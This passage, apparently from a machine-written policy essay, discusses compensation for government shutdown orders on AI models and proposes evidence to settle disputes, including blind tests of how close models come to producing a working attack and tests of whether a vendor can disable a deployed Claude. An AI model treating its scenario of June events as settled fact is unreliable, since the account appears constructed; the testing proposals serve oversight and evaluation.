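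Paying compensation for delay would avoid that difficulty. The state could owe businesses that depend on the system a fixed daily sum once a shutdown order had lasted, say, three days without a reviewer's approval, whether or not the danger later proved real. This would give innocent businesses some protection and the agency a reason to produce its evidence quickly. The money should come from the agency's own budget, or the officials who cause the delay will hardly notice the cost. The developer should not receive compensation if its own negligence led to the shutdown.

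### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Publishing the date of the government's technical assessment and Amazon's report, with any dangerous details removed, would help show whether the June order was a mistake. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. The assessment would support that account if it was completed before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, but undermine it if it was completed the following week.

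Independent testers could also apply Amazon's method to Fable with its original safeguards and to rival models, without knowing which model they were testing, and measure how close each came to producing a working attack on a realistic target. If only Fable produced one, the order would look much better justified than it does now.

To help resolve the Pentagon's dispute, engineers could try to disable or alter a deployed copy of Claude using only the access that Anthropic has. They should repeat the test with other suppliers' models. If they succeeded only with Claude, that would justify treating Anthropic differently. If several models proved vulnerable, the results would call for a rule that covered them all.

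The largest gap in the evidence is how much shutdowns harm people who depend on AI. Hospitals, banks and utilities could record how long they can work without a particular model before someone gets hurt or a payment fails. We can't work out that figure from the events in June, because Anthropic's older models kept running throughout.
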